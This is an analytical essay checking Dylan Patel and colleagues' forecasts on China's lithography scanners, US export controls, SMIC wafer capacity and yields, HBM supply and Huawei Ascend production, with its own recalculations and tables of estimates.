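Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) has tried to build DUV lithography scanners since 2002. Its only steady sales have been of i-line tools, an older type, which customers have mostly used for packaging chips. A DUV model from the early 2010s brought in about $50 million before SMEE dropped it. SMEE's more advanced 90nm machine, first prototyped in 2011, has had negligible sales.

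In November 2026 SMEE showed new systems for making chips and claimed that more than 90% of their key components were Chinese. DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026) reports that the systems are moving into volume production. The share of Chinese components doesn't measure how well a scanner aligns patterns, and the foreign components could include the hardest ones to make.

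**Huawei's toolmaker.** SiCarrier is a Huawei spin-off that had raised $2.8 billion by September 2025. Patel and colleagues wrote that its purpose was to copy foreign tools, and that Huawei bought machines partly to take them apart. Chinese fabs help by placing a domestic tool beside its foreign equivalent and running the same experiments on both. SMIC was reportedly testing an immersion scanner from SiCarrier's affiliate Yuliangsheng for 28nm in 2025. SiCarrier's role on 7nm lines is unclear.

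Materials are further behind. The AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese firms supply less than 1% of the photoresist for the two main kinds of DUV light. A fab with Chinese scanners would therefore still depend on Japan for photoresist.

### When China could make its own scanners

In the March 2026 interview, Patel said China would "for sure" have fully domestic DUV lithography by 2030. He thought it could probably make about 100 machines a year by then, compared with ASML's current output of hundreds, but called the number "a shot in the dark". One reason was that some Chinese scanners used Japanese lenses and stages, which China would have to learn to make.

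Four months later, Reuters reported that China had started producing immersion scanners, in a story carried by The Straits Times as *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). The maker is Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company founded in 2023 that has absorbed teams from SMEE and Yuliangsheng. It planned to build about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, with SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT among the expected customers. Within days, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that the company had delivered the first five and that testing for 28nm production had begun.

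Patel's number now looks better supported. Going from 20 machines in 2027 to 100 in 2030 would take growth of about 70% a year, which is fast but possible for a state-backed programme starting from a small base. The quality of the machines is more doubtful. Reuters' source said they needed more testing and were far from matching ASML's. JP Morgan analysts pointed out that high-volume production depends on yield, overlay, speed and reliability over thousands of wafers, which a few machines cannot demonstrate.

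| Forecast | Immersion DUV | EUV |
|---|---|---|
| Patel, March 2026 | Fully domestic by 2030, perhaps 100 a year | Working machines by 2030, but few of them |
| AI Futures Project, June 2026 | Large-scale use at 7nm between 2032 and 2038 | Large-scale use at 5nm between 2037 and 2044 |
| UBS, September 2026 | High-volume production in two to five years | Unlikely within ten years |

Patel and UBS forecast when China could make scanners, while the AI Futures Project forecast when fabs would use them for large-scale 7nm production. The group started from how long the same progress took at ASML and TSMC. It judged Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype to be about as good as ASML's machines of 2007. ASML took eight more years to launch the NXT:1980Di, and TSMC began 7nm production three years after that, so the same intervals give 2033 to 2036 for China.

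This method relies on one company's history, and the group lists reasons why China could be faster. Chinese engineers can study ASML's machines, hire its former staff and avoid approaches that failed for it. SMIC already has a 7nm process on which to test a new scanner, whereas ASML and its customers had to develop both the scanner and the process. But Aishengna's machines are only now being tested at 28nm, so Patel's "for sure" is reasonable for 28nm-class scanners but too confident for ones that could replace ASML's at 7nm.

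Patel expected China to have working EUV machines by 2030 but not to make many, because it would still face "production hell". He said ASML needed five to seven years to get from a working machine to mass production in a fab. If China took as long after 2030, it would reach mass production around 2035 to 2037, close to the early end of the AI Futures Project's range.

Reuters reported in December 2025 that a state-backed team in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year, using parts from old ASML machines and others bought second-hand. It fills almost an entire factory floor and generates EUV light, but had not yet produced a working chip. The AI Futures Project criticised forecasts of this kind as vague, since ASML had machines that could be called pre-commercial from 2006 to 2019. China had a "working" machine before Patel made his forecast if the word means generating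 EUV light, but the forecast is still open if it means printing usable chips.

The older scanners matter more for now. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, considered China's continued access to immersion machines a greater risk than the EUV prototype, according to TrendForce's (2025) summary of its report. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, by the AI Futures Project's count.

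### Patel's proposals and the toolmakers' objection

In 2023, Patel and colleagues listed twenty possible restrictions and warned that "half measures will not work". Besides scanners, the list included servicing, photoresist, masks, etching gases, machine components, chip design software and joint ventures.

By October 2024 they had changed their verdict on the controls from failure to "effective", but warned that the controls needed constant updates and stronger enforcement. Their proposals in *Fab Whack-A-Mole* were also firmer. The main one was to treat all Chinese fabs as interchangeable and presume that any imported tool would serve a restricted purpose unless the buyer showed otherwise. They also wanted monthly updates to the Entity List, with checks on adjacent facilities, and repeated inspections after tools were installed.

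They also wanted tighter limits on components than on finished tools, and thought fewer than 100 critical parts would need control. For example, the rules banned EUV machines but did not cover the mirrors that the German company Zeiss makes for them. ASML's contracts bar its core suppliers from selling EUV components to anyone else, but the Shenzhen team's second-hand parts show the limits of such contracts.

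The most drastic option was a 0% threshold for US content. At the time, the Entity List rules covered a foreign-made tool only if more than 25% of its content was American. At 0%, a single American component or piece of software would bring a tool under the rules, and Patel and colleagues said every Tokyo Electron tool contained at least one. The US could then block Dutch and Japanese sales and servicing without the consent of either government. Patel and colleagues predicted that this would leave existing Chinese fabs severely handicapped, if not inoperable, within six months, but they gave no supporting calculation.

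They admitted four costs:

- Allies would be offended, especially the Netherlands.
- China would retaliate severely.
- Foreign toolmakers would try to design out American parts, although the authors thought this impossible even in the medium term.
- Toolmakers would lose the operating data that machines in China send back, though Chinese law already limits this.

They concluded that the threshold "must be applied" if AI is going to transform society within a decade. In their closing summary, they said only that the US should consider applying it to Huawei's network.

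American toolmakers objected that controls reduce their sales and let foreign rivals take the market. Two California Democrats, Representative Zoe Lofgren and Senator Alex Padilla, supported them in a letter to the Commerce Department, warning that some companies risked a "death spiral". Patel and colleagues replied that the two years since October 2022 had been among the best in the toolmakers' history, with near-record revenue and higher margins. Lam had lost its largest customer, a Chinese flash memory maker, because of the controls, but recovered within a year. Applied Materials' finance chief had told investors that tools barred from China would go to other countries instead.

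This refutes the death spiral argument but doesn't fully answer the objection. Patel and colleagues pointed out that sales boomed partly because Chinese fabs were stockpiling and using loopholes. Good results under controls with loopholes are weak evidence that strict controls would be harmless. Lam's recovery is better evidence, though it also came partly from other customers in China.

They partly agreed with the toolmakers about foreign rivals. They opposed a US-only ban on any tool that a foreign competitor could supply instead, and preferred joint restrictions with allies on medium and hard tools. They would let Western companies keep selling easy tools, since Chinese suppliers would win that market anyway. Allowing those sales is somewhat at odds with their warning that every tool sold to China speeds up copying.

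Governments have since adopted some of these ideas. In December 2024 the US claimed control over foreign-made tools bound for listed fabs, even tools with very little American technology, but it exempted Japan and the Netherlands. Patel and colleagues welcomed the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan for proposing controls on components and closer alignment with allies, but noted that Swiss suppliers of critical parts would remain free to sell to China.

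Their warning about retaliation also proved right. In 2025 the US briefly imposed broad limits on chip design software, one of the twenty items from 2023. STEEL Team and colleagues recount that the US lifted them less than two months later in a trade deal tied to China's rare earths.

Others now share much of Patel's diagnosis. McGuire (2025), of the Council on Foreign Relations, told a House committee in November 2025 that equipment controls were working, "but not well enough". *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026) proposed judging scanners by what they can print instead of what the buyer declares. It also called for a presumption of denial across China and limits on servicing machines already there.

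In mid-2026 Congress was considering the MATCH Act, which would close off the NXT:1980Di route. China accounted for about 16% of ASML's sales in the first half of the year. Analysts quoted in *China’s DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say* (Liu, 2026) thought Chinese scanners would not threaten the company's dominance unless the US stepped in.

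## From wafers to AI chips: capacity, yield and memory

The number of AI chips China can make depends on how many wafers SMIC can process, what share of the dies work, and how much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) Huawei can get. HBM is a stack of memory chips that sits beside the processor and feeds it data. In 2023 Patel and colleagues expected none of these three factors to hold China back for long. By 2025 they thought an HBM shortage would cut Huawei's output by more than half.

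### How many wafers SMIC can process

In September 2023, Patel and colleagues estimated SMIC's capacity from its scanners. They had heard that its first 7nm fab would have 15 ASML immersion scanners by mid-2024. ASML claims that the best model in the series can make 330 exposures an hour. They halved that to 165, assuming that SMIC had an older model and used twice the dose of light. They also assumed that each wafer needed 60 exposures on these scanners.

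Fifteen scanners at 165 exposures an hour make 1.78 million exposures in a 30-day month, enough for 29,700 wafers with 60 layers each. Patel and colleagues rounded this to 30,000, but no scanner runs every hour of the month. If the scanners ran 80% of the time, they could process about 23,800 wafers. But Patel and colleagues thought only about 40 of the 60 layers needed such advanced scanners, which would raise that figure to about 35,600. So 30,000 was a reasonable estimate for 15 scanners, though the number of scanners was hearsay.

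Later estimates cover all of SMIC's advanced sites. In *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) expected nearly 50,000 wafers a month in 2025. That September, Patel and colleagues gave what they called a conservative estimate for 7nm and below: 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Huawei's own fabs could add to this.

Capacity at the end of a year is a poor guide to how many chips were finished that year, because production is slow. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into finished Ascends, Huawei's AI processors, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC. At SMIC's pace, a wafer started in May yields finished chips in January.

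### How many dies work

Defects land on a wafer more or less at random, and a single one can ruin a die. The simplest formula for yield is:

yield = exp(−A × D0)

A is the die area in square centimetres, and D0 is the average number of fatal defects per square centimetre. Multiplying them gives the average number of fatal defects per die, and the exponential gives the chance that a die has none. Yield therefore falls quickly as dies get larger.

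In 2023, Patel and colleagues, citing contacts in China, reported a D0 of about 0.14 for N+2 and said TSMC's N5 and N6 processes had about half that. In a 2026 analysis, the research group Epoch AI assumed for illustration that 70% of Huawei's phone chips work, which implies a D0 of 0.26. The table applies all three values to Epoch AI's die sizes and to Nvidia's 814 mm² H100.

| Die | D0 = 0.07 (TSMC) | D0 = 0.14 (SMIC, 2023 report) | D0 = 0.26 (illustration) |
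|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9020 phone chip, 137 mm² | 91% | 83% | 70% |
| Ascend 950 die, about 400 mm² | 76% | 57% | 35% |
| Ascend 910C die, about 665 mm² | 63% | 39% | 18% |
| H100-size die, 814 mm² | 57% | 32% | 12% |

AI chip yields can be higher than this because designers include spare cores and switch off faulty ones. Nvidia, for example, sells H100s with 132 of their 144 core blocks switched on. But the formula doesn't account for chips lost because they run too slowly or use too much power. Patel and colleagues called the share of chips lost this way the more important unknown.

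They also claimed that 30,000 wafers a month at 50% yield could supply more than 10 million H100 dies a year. About 63 dies of that size fit on a wafer, so 360,000 wafers a year would give 11.3 million working dies. The arithmetic is right, but the 50% yield is harder to defend, since their own D0 gives 32%, or about 7.3 million dies. At a D0 of 0.26, the total falls to 2.7 million. The dies would also match the H100 only in size, because Nvidia's chip uses a denser TSMC process. And they assumed that all of SMIC's output would go to AI chips and none to phones.

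### From "good yield" to "poor"

Patel and colleagues had three reasons for saying in 2023 that SMIC's yield was good. The first was the defect density (D0) they had heard. The second was that they thought the transistors and lower wiring looked clean in TechInsights' images. The third was that posts on Chinese forums suggested phones with the chip performed similarly, while a company with poor yields often has to accept more variable chips. They admitted that none of this evidence was "bullet proof". They expected SMIC to be able to make large AI dies within about two years.

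In April 2025 they wrote of "lackluster domestic yields", and that September they called the yields of SMIC's 7nm-class processes "poor". They blamed immaturity, export controls and the difficulty of making dies as large as the Ascend's.

Die size explains much of the change. With the same D0 of 0.14, SMIC would get a good yield on phone chips and a poor one on Ascends. But "immaturity" is hard to reconcile with their 2023 description of a healthy process already in high-volume production. Either the D0 they had heard was too low or their standard had changed, and they didn't say which.

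TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (March 2026) was more pessimistic about N+3, arguing that the process was too new, and DUV too limited, for SMIC to get acceptable yields on large data-centre chips.

According to Epoch AI, though, Huawei was already mass-producing the Ascend 950 on N+3 by then. Huawei had replaced the 910C's two 665 mm² dies with two of about 400 mm², probably to improve yield. The smaller dies fit TechInsights' point about large dies, but mass production does not fit its conclusion that N+3 was unviable for AI. The process may still be uneconomical by normal commercial standards, but those matter less to Huawei because it can't buy from TSMC.

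### TSMC's dies and Samsung's memory

Most early Ascends used dies made by TSMC, so they did not depend on SMIC's yields. Patel, Nishball and Xie wrote that Huawei bought about $500 million of 7nm wafers from TSMC through another Chinese company, Sophgo, and got 2.9 million dies from them. They also wrote that every 910B and 910C that the US government, TechInsights and others had obtained contained TSMC dies. At TSMC's yield in the table, each wafer would give about 50 good dies, so the price works out to about $8,700 per wafer, which is plausible.

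A 910B has one die and a 910C has two, so the stockpile was enough for 800,000 of the 910B and 1.05 million of the 910C. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and would ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. They expected the TSMC dies to run out within nine months but thought SMIC could take over.

They overstated SMIC's potential output when they wrote that 20,000 wafers a month could yield "millions of Ascend die per month". A wafer holds only about 80 dies of that size, so even a perfect yield would give only about 1.6 million a month. At 39% yield, the figure is about 620,000 a month, or 7.5 million a year. Their broader point still holds, since SMIC could make more than a million dies a year with less than a tenth of its advanced capacity.

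Memory was harder to replace. By their count, China had obtained 13 million HBM stacks from abroad, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung. The US announced its HBM controls on 2 December 2024 but did not require full compliance until 31 December, and Samsung shipped 7 million stacks in between. Each 910C needs eight stacks, so 13 million would be enough for about 1.6 million chips.

More HBM reached China after the deadline. Patel, Nishball and Xie alleged that the Samsung distributor CoAsia supplied HBM to Faraday, a chip design company that had it packaged with cheap processors and sent to China. The rules allowed such packages, and weak solder made the memory easy to remove. SemiAnalysis reported the scheme to the US government in January 2025 and later believed it had stopped.

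Patel and colleagues expected China to use up its foreign HBM by the end of 2025. By their own numbers, it would probably last longer. If a 910B takes four stacks, the Ascend chips from 2024 and 2025 would use about 8 million stacks, leaving 5 million. Packaging failures and other Chinese buyers would account for some of the remainder. Epoch AI allowed for both and still estimated that Huawei entered 2026 with enough stockpiled HBM for 280,000 more 910Cs.

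### Why Patel called the controls effective

Once the imports ran out, Huawei would depend on CXMT, China's largest maker of DRAM, the working memory used to build HBM. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, so Huawei's output would fall by more than 60%. They calculated that Huawei could have made more than 5 million with unlimited memory.

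This is why they again described export controls as effective. As further evidence, they cited China's negotiators, who had asked Washington to relax the limits on HBM but not those on lithography machines or access to TSMC.

The 5 million figure probably overstates how much the controls reduced China's AI chip production. Making that many chips would take 10 million dies, or about 27,000 wafers a month at 39% yield and 58,000 at 18%. SMIC would have had to use nearly half of its expected 2026 capacity for Ascends at the higher yield and almost all of it at the lower. But even a fifth of the 5 million would be more than three times as many chips as CXMT's memory could support.

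The verdict also applies mainly to the memory controls. The rules on processors had failed to stop Huawei from getting 2.9 million dies, and China brought in more than half of its HBM stockpile during the month of notice the US government gave. In 2023, Patel and colleagues had complained that the export controls covered no equipment for making HBM or for advanced packaging. Washington later restricted the memory itself, and this mattered more than any of its measures on 7nm wafers.

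They also concluded that the US should let Nvidia sell better chips to China only once Chinese companies could make comparable ones in large numbers.

### How many Ascends Huawei has made

The US government's estimate was much lower. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make only 200,000 Ascend chips that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). Patel and colleagues, whose own estimate was 805,000, said this was "significantly off the mark". Kessler may have left out chips with TSMC dies, which would explain much of the gap. Epoch AI later estimated 800,000, but this only partly confirms Patel and colleagues' figure because it uses some of SemiAnalysis's data on memory.

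These estimates affect policy. A letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025) cited reporting that US officials had considered estimates of Huawei's production capacity when they decided in December 2025 to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China.

For 2026, Epoch AI's central estimate is 1.5 million Ascends, which matches a Wall Street Journal report of Huawei's own expectation:

| Chip | Source of memory | Estimated units in 2026 |
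|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Non-HBM memory, possibly from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM left from earlier years | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

If this estimate is right, Patel and colleagues were wrong to predict that production would fall. Their forecast for chips with Chinese HBM was close, but they underestimated how many chips Huawei could make without it. In 2025 they had considered slower memory but dismissed it as unsuitable for leading models. Huawei instead designed the 950PR for prefill, the stage in which a model reads a prompt. Prefill needs a lot of calculation but less memory bandwidth than writing the answer. The 950PR has half the bandwidth of the older 910C, so counting each one as one Ascend makes the total look better than it is.

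CXMT has made slow progress on HBM. In *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) estimated that only 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month went to HBM at the end of 2025. They expected 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 55,000 by the end of 2027. They put the yield of its HBM3, the generation it was trying to stabilise, at about 25%, combining a 35% yield for making the memory dies with a 70% yield for stacking and packaging them. CXMT also has little commercial reason to hurry, because ordinary DRAM currently earns higher margins and gives more than three times as many bits per wafer. Wang, Xie and Patel therefore expected the government to push the company towards HBM. They also reported that some foreign HBM was still reaching China through third countries.

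Huawei's 1.5 million chips have the computing power of about 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2026. In testimony to the US Senate, Feith (2026) cited an Institute for Progress estimate that put Huawei at 1% to 2% of US production.

### Memory or wafers

Liang and Li (2026) argued in a July DIGITIMES commentary, *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, that SMIC's capacity was a more immediate constraint than the ability to design chips. This doesn't contradict Patel, who ranked memory ahead of capacity as a constraint, but it suggests that wafers are scarcer than his 2025 model implied.

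Epoch AI's estimate includes 1.07 million Ascend 950s, Huawei's newest AI chips. Each uses two dies, and about 143 dies fit on a wafer. At yields of 35% to 57%, SMIC would therefore need roughly 2,200 to 3,600 wafers a month to make them, well under a tenth of its estimated capacity. Every 10 million phone chips would take roughly another 2,200 to 2,600 wafers a month.

If wafers are still short, SMIC's N+3 yields could be much worse than those in the table, its capacity could be smaller than Patel thinks, or it may have moved only a small part of that capacity to N+3. Huawei may also have enough wafers while its rivals don't. Cambricon, a Chinese AI chip designer, was aiming for 500,000 chips in 2026, and Tom's Hardware noted that SMIC would have to take capacity from other important customers to make them. Memory is probably still the tighter limit for Huawei's best chips, while wafers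 may be the tighter one for smaller companies and for chips that don't use HBM.

In September 2026 Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said capacity for its AI chips was too tight to meet even Chinese demand, according to SETN's *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市* (2026). Huawei also cut the maximum size of its planned Ascend 960 system from 15,488 chips to 4,096, which outside experts attributed to shortages of capacity and HBM. At the same event it brought the training version of the 960 forward by three quarters, as Peddie (2026) reported in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*. Xu also said Ascends now outsell Nvidia's chips in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), but Nvidia's sales there had collapsed by then.

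Memory should matter less over time. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers, but only 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory would grow from 2.7 times to 9 times because its chips would improve faster. SMIC's lack of EUV would then become the bigger handicap, and Huawei's output from Chinese HBM would still be only about 1% of Nvidia's.

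### Fast and slow AI progress

Whether China's chip shortage matters in the long run depends on how quickly AI becomes valuable. In his March 2026 interview, Patel argued that rapid progress favours the US. He estimated that American companies were investing nearly $1 trillion in datacentres that year, and expected OpenAI and Anthropic each to have about 10 gigawatts of computing capacity by the end of 2027. If AI earns high returns, the revenue pays for more chips, which bring better models and more revenue. China doesn't have the computing capacity to do the same.

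Patel also expected Chinese developers to find it harder to learn from American models. They can train their own models on the answers and reasoning that American ones produce, a method called distillation. If American companies sell finished work and hide the reasoning, Chinese developers will have less material to train on.

If returns are disappointing, the US will have spent heavily for little benefit while China builds a complete domestic supply chain. Patel thought China could then eventually produce more than the US and its allies. When the interviewer summarised this as the US winning on fast timelines and China on long ones, Patel agreed but said he didn't know what "fast" meant. He added that the US could win without anyone having to believe in artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks).

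The production estimates support the first half of the argument, since Huawei is far behind in 2026. They also suggest that "slow" would have to mean well after 2030. Epoch AI calculated that, in an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei's output in 2030 would be only 12% to 18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. Patel would not estimate when China might overtake the West, because he thought the uncertainty by 2035 was too large.
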